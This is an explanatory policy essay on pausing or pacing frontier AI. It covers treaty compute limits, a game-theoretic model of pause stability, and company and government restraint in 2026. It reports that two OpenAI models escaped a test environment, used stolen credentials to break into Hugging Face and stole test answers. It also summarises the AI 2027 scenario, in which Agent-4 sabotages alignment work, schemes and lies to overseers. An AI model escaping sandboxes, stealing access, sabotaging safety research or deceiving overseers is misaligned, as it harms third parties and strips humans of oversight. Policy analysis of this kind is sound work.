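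The limit on unmonitored chips helps enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. A group with such a cluster, unmonitored, could therefore train small models freely but would need a long time to break the ban.

Countries would have 120 days to find their larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inside the data centres, inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun a sample of the declared work. They might also require slower connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so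 a data centre with slow connections could run models for customers but not train a large one.

The draft also restricts research into more capable general-purpose AI, better AI chips, and ways to train models outside monitored facilities, but it exempts specific applications such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower protections.

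Scher and colleagues include the restrictions on research reluctantly. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, inspectors must monitor clusters that are three times smaller each year. A limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single H100 after about two and a half years. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor those even if governments could. If research restrictions slowed the decline to a factor of 1.3 a year, the limit would take more than ten years to reach a single chip.

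A sudden discovery would leave less time to adjust. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, or about two years of ordinary progress. An approach unlike today's deep learning might need so little compute that the limits would no longer work.

The draft also assumes that existing models are too weak to do much AI research themselves. That was reasonable in August 2025, but it is much less safe now that METR has found that AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic. A treaty signed today would probably need to control what people do with existing models as well as what they train. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring use is harder than monitoring training, and might become impossible as models improve.

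They acknowledge that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty, so they propose building up to it in stages. If the United States paused alone, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years.

### How long a leader can pause alone

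A six-month lead may allow a pause of more than six months. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the model, the leader at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field, and going at that pace carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Compute doubles every six months, but the speed of research rises only with the square root of compute.

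The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where G is the gap in capability, a is the speed of the follower's own research, and δ is the share of the gap that it closes each month by learning from the leader. This formula holds the follower's research speed constant; the full model lets it grow. As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to copy, so it slows down.

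In the baseline, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from copying, and the leader can pause for 12 months before losing its lead. The AI Futures Project had proposed the 12-month figure, and Gan worked backwards from it to find how much the follower must be copying. A follower that copied nothing would need only six months to catch up, as Scher and colleagues suggest. How long the leader can pause therefore depends heavily on how much the follower learns from it, which Gan did not measure directly.

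If the leading country pauses for 12 months to work on safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 80 per cent in a race to 29 per cent, assuming the first country to finish can also end the danger from the other country's AI. If the follower instead carries on to the end, the same pause lowers the chance only from 99 to 94 per cent. A country that uses its lead to make the world safe therefore also needs a way to deal with its rival's AI.

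### Why a mutual pause gets harder to keep

In Gan's model, a pause by both countries can last longer and reduce the danger more than a pause by one. If the first country to finish ends the danger from both, a 24-month pause reduces the chance of catastrophe to 7 per cent, and a 36-month pause to 2.3 per cent.

During the pause, however, both countries keep adding chips. The follower is still just as far behind, but if it secretly restarts, it has more compute to catch up with. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The leader therefore has less and less time to notice and respond, which is what Gan means by a clock.

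To see when the pause breaks down, Gan gives each country a score of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while its rival advances. Inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m times a month. The chance that a cheat escapes discovery for w months is then e^(−mw). A country that gets caught ends up in a race, so keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

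2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw))

Deterring cheating requires mw to be at least 0.383, where m is the rate at which inspectors find evidence, in discoveries a month, and w is the number of months they have to find it. A shorter window therefore requires a higher rate. Inspections cost each country 27 times m, and a country gains only 1.5 by avoiding a race, so it will pay for a rate of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 discoveries a month. At that rate, inspectors need a window of at least 6.9 months to deter cheating. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9, and from then on enough monitoring costs more than the pause is worth.

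Changing the assumptions moves that date considerably:

| Change from the baseline | Last month in which countries could sustain the pause |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never sustainable |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower must match the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
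| Copying supplies 41 per cent of the follower's initial progress | 2.5 |
| The follower copies nothing | Never sustainable |
| An unrestrained takeoff lasts 36 months | 19.1 |

Gan chose the scores and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast of how long a treaty would last. With the much higher risks from the takeoff part of the model, the countries could sustain a pause only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let its rival advance than restart, so its threat to respond would not be believable. The more reliable finding is that a pause becomes harder to police as chips accumulate, even if nobody cheats.

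The model may make an agreement look easier to keep than it would be. At the start, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating would have only a 32 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. That would deter a country that calculates as Gan assumes, but a nervous government would probably want better odds. The model may also be too pessimistic in one respect. It treats any overtaking as decisive, although in the baseline the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after restarting. The follower's temporary lead matters only if the follower can make use of it in the meantime.

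In Gan's baseline, the follower's catch-up time shrinks during a pause because compute keeps growing. If the number of chips stopped growing, the catch-up time would stay the same unless secret improvements in methods shortened it. The MIRI draft similarly allows for limits on annual chip production because stockpiled chips would let a country build superintelligence sooner after leaving the treaty. A five-year pause, such as the one in the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, would therefore need slower chip growth, cheaper monitoring or some other safeguard that Gan's baseline lacks.

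### How fast capabilities spread

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the models. The time these open-weight models take to match the best closed ones is a rough measure of how long only the frontier companies have a new capability.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests.

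The gap is somewhat wider for hacking skills. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on tests with private questions and by four to six months on public ones. Developers may have tuned open models to the public tests, or the questions may have been in the training data. Comparisons of released models also leave out the stronger ones that companies keep for internal use.

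Even a ten-month gap is a problem for a company that hopes to make the world safe by withholding a dangerous capability, because others may publish something similar within a year, and nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. After the leader stopped, a follower four months behind would need about four months to catch up if it learned nothing from the leader, and very roughly eight if it learned as much from the leader as in Gan's baseline.

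The short gap is weaker evidence against limits on compute, because companies train the leading open-weight models on large clusters too. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, five times as much as the MIRI draft would allow, so a worldwide limit would restrain its developer along with the developers of closed models. The gap mainly shows how quickly one well-equipped company can follow another, and is much weaker evidence of what a small group could do with a few chips.

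### What governments could lose permanently

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, lists fifteen developments that could end governments' ability to restrain AI and judges how easily governments could reverse each one. They fall into four groups:

- **Governments lose track of chips.** Smuggling or ordinary sales could spread chips too widely, new factories could open in more countries, or developers could learn to deceive the systems that monitor chips.
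- **Training limits stop working.** This could happen through better algorithms, a new kind of AI, or methods for training across many small sites.
- **Someone builds a dangerous model.** Its developer might release it, someone might steal it, or it might learn to spread by itself.
- **Restraint becomes politically impossible.** People could come to depend on AI, companies could lobby against limits, or rival countries could refuse inspections.

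Barnett considers several of the political obstacles reversible. For example, a government that refuses inspections this year can accept them next year. But he thinks it would be difficult to gather up chips after they had spread around the world, and almost impossible to undo algorithmic progress, because people can't unlearn a method.

He also thinks undoing the creation of a dangerous model would be almost impossible. The weights of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and normal training produces many copies. Even if a developer deleted them all, it could not prove this to a rival government.

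His definition of a dangerous model includes any model that can substantially help to build a more dangerous successor, even if it is harmless itself. By that definition, the most advanced companies may already be close to building one. Once such models exist, restricting human researchers achieves much less, because AI can carry on the research.

Barnett advises preparing now. Governments could require new AI chips to report their location, encourage customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, and pay for research on how to tell training apart from ordinary use. They could also require companies to report what their models can do. None of this would stop AI development today, so even a government that doubts it will ever want a pause could reasonably adopt some of these measures as insurance.

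However, Barnett doesn't estimate how likely any of the fifteen developments is, or when it might happen. Uncertainty about the point of no return is a good argument for measures with small downsides, but it can't by itself justify measures with large ones, since people could make the same argument about almost any danger. The measures also have political downsides. If most chips stay in a few large data centres, whoever controls those data centres gains power over everyone who depends on them.

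### Whether a pause stores up progress

Critics argue that a pause would only postpone progress, because companies would keep buying chips and researchers would keep having ideas. When the pause ended, developers could use all of these at once, and AI might advance much faster than it would have without a pause. People often call this stored-up progress an "overhang". Carlsmith shares the worry that such a sudden advance could harm a society that has not had time to adapt.

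In Gan's model, if compute doubles every six months, a country has 64 times as much after a 36-month pause. When the leader restarts, it makes in 3.6 months the progress that would have taken 18 without the pause. A pause meant to give people more time would make the later takeoff five times as fast.

The usual reply is that safety research also accumulates. In the model, a year of safety research at the ordinary rate cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 per cent of its previous value. The countries also shift compute from capability research to safety during the pause. A 36-month pause can therefore make catastrophe much less likely, despite the sprint at the end.

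This result depends on two assumptions that the critics would dispute. The first is that what researchers learn from today's models will still protect people from far stronger ones. If researchers need those stronger models to discover what goes wrong with them, they would learn much less during a pause. The second is that each increase in capability carries a fixed risk, however quickly developers make it. But the main worry about a sudden jump is that nobody would have time to notice a problem and correct it before the next increase.

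A better reply is that governments can limit the burst of progress that could follow a pause. Limits on chip production would leave fewer chips to use when the pause ends, and limits on research would leave fewer new methods. Governments could also raise the permitted size of training runs gradually, as in the staged regime that Carlsmith favours, so that developers could never use all the accumulated compute at once.

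A gradual release works only if governments end the pause deliberately. If the agreement collapses, each country can use all its chips immediately. In Gan's model, the growing stock of chips also makes the agreement harder to keep. Slowing chip production would help with both problems, but it would leave people with fewer chips for running the AI they already use, including systems that pose little danger.

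## Restraint by AI companies and governments so far

No government has adopted anything like the MIRI draft treaty, but companies and officials have held AI back in smaller ways, especially in 2026. Their actions fall into four grades, from weakest to strongest:

- **Calls:** someone asks for restraint.
- **Commitments:** a company or government promises restraint, or practises it, though no law requires it.
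- **Binding rules:** a government can punish anyone who doesn't comply.
- **Measured slowing:** AI improves more slowly than it otherwise would have.

Calls for restraint have often led to nothing. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk. No lab paused, no government imposed a moratorium, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

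In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives a reason for having ignored such proposals. He argues that extra time in 2023 would have done little for alignment research, which tries to make AI behave as people intend, because models could then barely act on their own or deceive anyone. He compares studying them for these dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, and says today's models are much more informative. He may be right, but a company that reasons this way will consider slowing down only once its models are powerful, which is also when they earn the most money.

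### What companies have held back

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public because of the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concluded that the model was a real advance in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

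Anthropic presumably lost sales, but only for about two months. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The delay gave defenders a head start, but it limited only who could use the model, not Anthropic's ability to build the next one.

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. It published the weights in November, so other developers could try to train the missing skills back in. Still, few people who think China will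 never hold back would have predicted this.

OpenAI paused some of its training after a serious accident in July, when two of its models broke out of a test environment. The models reached the open internet through a previously unknown flaw and used stolen credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they stole the answers to the hacking test they were taking.

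OpenAI had a second reason to slow down. Its safety policy committed it to pausing development of a model that posed a "Critical" risk, and on 7 August it decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached that level in hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did:

- It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.
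- It put its largest planned run of this kind on hold until it had more evidence that its models were safe.
- It extended its monitoring, at a cost of roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. Smaller training runs and product work continued. On 3 September, sixteen days after announcing the pause, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the model came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. At first OpenAI gave it only to a limited group of businesses so that they could fix their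 weaknesses, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos.

The pause cost OpenAI money and delayed some research, so the restraint was real. But OpenAI wrote the policy, judged its own model against it, and decided when to resume. An outside regulator might have set a different standard, or enforced the same one for longer.

### The calls of 2026

The Hugging Face incident alarmed many people inside the companies. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools" for slowing down, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

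The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduces an early count of who had signed:

| Company | Signatures | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
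| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The shares are rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. They also understate support among senior researchers, who signed more often than other employees.

Mowshowitz thinks the statement attracted so many signatories because it asked only for the ability to slow down. Someone could sign it while believing that a slowdown would be premature, so the signatures don't prove support for slowing down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that the signatories he had spoken to did not want a pause. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the wording played down the danger. He said that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it immediately.

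On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let third parties verify it. The legislators had sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

Nine days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In January he had called even substantially slowing AI untenable, but now he wrote that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network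 of hijacked computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its competitors.
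2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. **Global coordination.** Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments where they can verify compliance.

Amodei thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time for alignment, but he did not propose to halt training. He also expected a coordinated slowdown to preserve America's lead. China would have to accept that lead, and the failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that it may not.

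Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. No frontier company had responded similarly to the pause letter three years earlier. But Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, notes that other forces were still pushing the industry to go faster.

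On 30 November Amodei outlined a law based on his proposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The government could block training or releases. A company would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

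This wait would slow development most when AI was improving fastest. Suppose a company normally needs 120 days to build each new model with the help of the last. The wait would stretch this to 180 to 210 days, so the company would build models 33 to 43 per cent more slowly. If AI became so good at research that building a model took only 30 days, the same wait would slow the company by 67 to 75 per cent. However good AI became, the company could not go through more than about six generations a year. It could partly avoid this slowdown by making each generation a larger step, or by using older models for research during the wait.

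On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass humans. Companies would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each threshold, much as in the staged regime Carlsmith favours. Altman and Brockman argued that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

Neither company has agreed to stop. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

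### Who should slow down

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar and still an adviser, thinks AI companies should restrain themselves. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he told them to do so without asking for anything in return. Sacks would rather let people sue companies over harmful products than require approval in advance. In a September interview with CBS News he called fears about AI "a panic", and in November he dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control.

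Sacks is right that a company can slow down without a law, as OpenAI briefly did, but a long slowdown would put it at a disadvantage to its competitors. Regulation often favours large companies, but the proposed wait would most restrict the companies with the best models, including Anthropic. Small competitors might find audits harder to afford, so whether a law favoured large companies would depend on its details.

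The calls for restraint leave it unclear who should act first, so each group has a reason to wait for another. Company leaders want the government to set binding rules for everyone, Sacks wants companies to restrain themselves, and the state lawmakers want companies to reach an agreement before governments can catch up.

An agreement between companies to slow down might also be illegal. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an unlawful agreement among competitors. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered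 a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Whatever the outcome of the lawsuit, the threat of others gives lawyers a reason to advise against coordination that would make slowing down easier.

At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on what he now calls "Super Intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards. These promises could make a later slowdown easier to verify, but they set no limit on capability. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* notes that Trump supported building more data centres at the same time. The White House has considered making the accord binding.

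### Laws and diplomacy

The US government has already used existing powers to restrict access to AI models. In mid-June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security. The controls barred foreign nationals, including some Anthropic employees, from using the models, and Anthropic suspended them entirely to comply. The government lifted the controls two to three weeks later. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that it also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

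This is good evidence that a government can restrain a frontier company quickly, even one it hopes will beat China. But the order restricted access to finished models and did not prevent Anthropic from training new ones. Nolan also describes the administration's approach as chaotic, with few rules and little transparency. Companies would find it hard to plan a safer pace of development around sudden orders like this.

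State laws are more predictable but less restrictive. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not limit how capable their models may become. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI regulation elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

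In Congress, two members introduced a bill to pause AI development on 3 September, which Semafor called largely symbolic. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three more substantial proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Main differences |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
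| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Of the proposed bills, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Amodei wants, and it has one Republican backer. Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's own proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

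Foreign governments have mostly just called for restraint. During the UN General Assembly in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing". Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The Future of Life Institute welcomed the calls for pacing but also demanded that every country license AI systems before development and before release, and halt the development of AI that improves itself (Aguirre, 2026).

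On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office said the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. Hassabis endorsed the idea. The compact could help countries trust one another's inspections, but nothing in the outline would slow AI directly. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain may have no binding rules for some time.

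During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei applauded these moves in a November essay. A hotline may stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but it commits neither country to slowing down. Chinese companies have meanwhile continued to release stronger models. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November, claiming that it rivals the best American models.

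### Whether progress has slowed

The available measurements show AI progress speeding up. On 9 November, two months after Amodei's call, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reports that the model scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The previous record was 169, held by GPT-6 Astra. The best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it would have risen about 2.6 points in the 67 days between the two launches, but it rose 5. Records come in jumps, so a single jump is weak evidence of a new trend, but it isn't a sign of a slowdown.

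In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR found a larger change in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Based on OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict the company's own code, loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

Neither measurement is a reliable test of the September call. Developers had probably done much of the work on Fable 5.2 before Amodei published his essay, and most of the fall in loss also came before then. AI might also have advanced faster without OpenAI's pause and the other restrictions, but restraint this small would barely show in the measurements. At 14 points a year, stopping all progress for two weeks would lower the best score by about half a point, and OpenAI paused only part of its training.

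The pause does not seem to have seriously harmed OpenAI either. By mid-November, its GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index. A company can evidently pause some training for two weeks and still compete at the frontier, but this is little evidence of the effects of a six-month pause.

### Whether restraint is impossible or already under way

People who think nobody will slow AI can point out that more than three years of calls to do so have produced no measured slowdown. Anthropic released a record-breaking model two months after its chief executive asked the industry to slow down. The companies that have held something back gave up little, and none has yet let a competitor take a lasting lead for the sake of safety. This is consistent with the view that competition lets companies make small sacrifices but not large ones.

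However, the record counts against the stronger claim that restraint is impossible. OpenAI paused training when its own policy required it, and the US government took a frontier model off the market within about a week of its release. Amodei also changed his mind, and by September he was asking for something close to what he had called untenable. His January prediction could still turn out to be right, but his opinion is no longer good evidence for it.

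There is good evidence that political support for restraint is growing. After the July statement, Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of the AI Futures Project, became substantially more optimistic that people would choose a careful path. P(R), the chance of substantial restraint in the earlier formula, should be higher now than it was in 2023. However, most of the new commitments concern testing, monitoring and audits. These can make a slowdown possible, but a company can meet all of them while advancing as fast as before.

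The bigger problem with the SAFE AI Act is that it may take effect too late. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. If the AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is roughly right, the law's limits would start after the period they were meant to control. Any earlier slowdown would depend on voluntary action or existing government powers.

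## Scenarios in which racing is the default

Whether any law or agreement comes in time depends on when the decisive choices arise and who makes them. Scenario writers try to work this out in detail. In the best-known takeoff scenarios, companies and countries race by default, and restraint fails, comes too late, or succeeds mainly through luck. These outcomes follow partly from how the writers built the stories, so they don't by themselves show that restraint can't work.

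### The path to the vote in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best known of these scenarios, and Vice President JD Vance has read it. It follows a single timeline from mid-2025 to October 2027, then splits into two endings. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, leads the field, with its competitors three to nine months behind, and DeepCent, also fictional, leads in China.

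OpenBrain uses each of its AI systems to help build the next. In early 2026, Agent-1 speeds up the company's algorithmic progress by 50 per cent. By March 2027 Agent-3 has automated coding, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI, partly because experiments still need computing power. By September, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

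In the scenario AI 2027, China's government starts merging its AI companies' research in mid-2026, and in February 2027 its spies steal Agent-2, a model built by the leading American company, OpenBrain. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage. By August the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is two months behind, so OpenBrain can spend roughly two months on safety before it loses its lead.

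In September OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them:

- When they add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some alignment tasks, as if the model had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work.
- Probes of the model's internal activity suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover, sometimes when its task gives it no reason to. The probes also produce false alarms.
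- Experiments on deliberately misaligned models indicate that OpenBrain's methods could not reliably detect or remove this kind of scheming.

None of this proves that Agent-4 is scheming, but the narrator tells readers that it is. Readers therefore judge the coming decision knowing something that the people making it don't.

The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, but the company's leaders hesitate because DeepCent is close behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. European leaders demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. The technology industry and the intelligence agencies answer that AGI is inevitable and that America has to be first. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials to decide what to do. Some members stand to lose a great deal of power if they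 slow down.

### The two endings

In the race ending, the committee lets OpenBrain continue with some extra safety measures, which don't work. Agent-4 builds a successor that shares its goals instead of the company's. Eli Lifland summarises what follows in a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 50). Companies and government departments hand more and more decisions to the AI because it is so capable, and in 2028 robots begin building more robots. The American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, arrange a sham peace deal between their countries. In 2030 AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon.

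In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, so two changed votes would have reversed the decision. OpenBrain cuts off the private channel between copies of Agent-4, questions them separately, and catches them telling contradictory lies. It shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, a weaker model that reasons in English so people can read its thoughts. Safer-1 speeds up AI research twentyfold, compared with seventyfold for Agent-4.

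By December DeepCent has caught up with OpenBrain. OpenBrain eventually regains the lead because the president forces its five closest American competitors to sell it most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20 to 50 per cent. Its new safety methods work, though nobody can be sure of this at the time. The companies' leaders and senior officials end up controlling an obedient superintelligence, and they mostly use it well.

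Superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the race ending and in April 2028 in the slowdown ending. The delay of about four months is enough to save humanity in the story, but it is very little restraint compared with the decades that the MIRI draft treaty allows for.

The committee's vote is the most dramatic choice in the story, but people consider restraint at several other points:

| Date in the story | Opportunity for restraint | Result |
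|---|---|---|
| July 2027 | OpenBrain's American competitors ask for rules to slow it down | The president already supports OpenBrain |
| August 2027 | China proposes talks on arms control | The talks go nowhere |
| October 2027 | The Oversight Committee votes | It races in one ending and slows down in the other |
| December 2027 (slowdown ending) | The United States and China discuss a pause | They agree on nothing |
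| July 2028 (slowdown ending) | The two countries' superintelligent AIs negotiate a treaty | Both governments accept it |

In this story, China wants a deal in August and again in December because it is afraid of losing, while American officials prefer to increase their lead. By December, engineers on both sides think they could verify an agreement, but neither government trusts the other enough to sign one. The only treaty comes after superintelligence exists, and the AIs design it.

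### Situational Awareness

In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, Aschenbrenner saw even less room for restraint. He argued that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027, and that automated researchers might then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He expected the resulting superintelligence to give its holder a decisive military advantage, and he expected the US government to take charge of the work before it was built.

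On these assumptions, the main choice left is whether the United States or China wins. Aschenbrenner wanted companies to protect their secrets much better, partly so that the United States would have a lead of perhaps two years instead of two months. *AI 2027* describes roughly what he feared. China steals Agent-2, and the theft is a large part of why OpenBrain has so little time.

Aschenbrenner recommends racing, though with care, while *AI 2027* describes a race that Kokotajlo and colleagues would rather avoid. They write that they "do not endorse many of the choices made in either branch", although they think slowing down is better than racing. Aschenbrenner's plan relies on American leaders using part of their lead to improve safety, whereas the leaders in *AI 2027* are divided about whether to use any of it.

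### Whether the slowdown is realistic

Critics disagree about whether the scenario is too pessimistic or too optimistic. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, the researcher Max Harms, writing for himself rather than for MIRI, calls the race ending the only realistic one of the two. He thinks the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles" and should be labeled an exercise in hope. He also expects closer competition than in the story, with several American companies about level and China perhaps ahead by August 2027.

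The AI Futures Project later explored a closer race in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain as 2027 begins. If OpenBrain slowed down alone, it would have even less time before others caught up.

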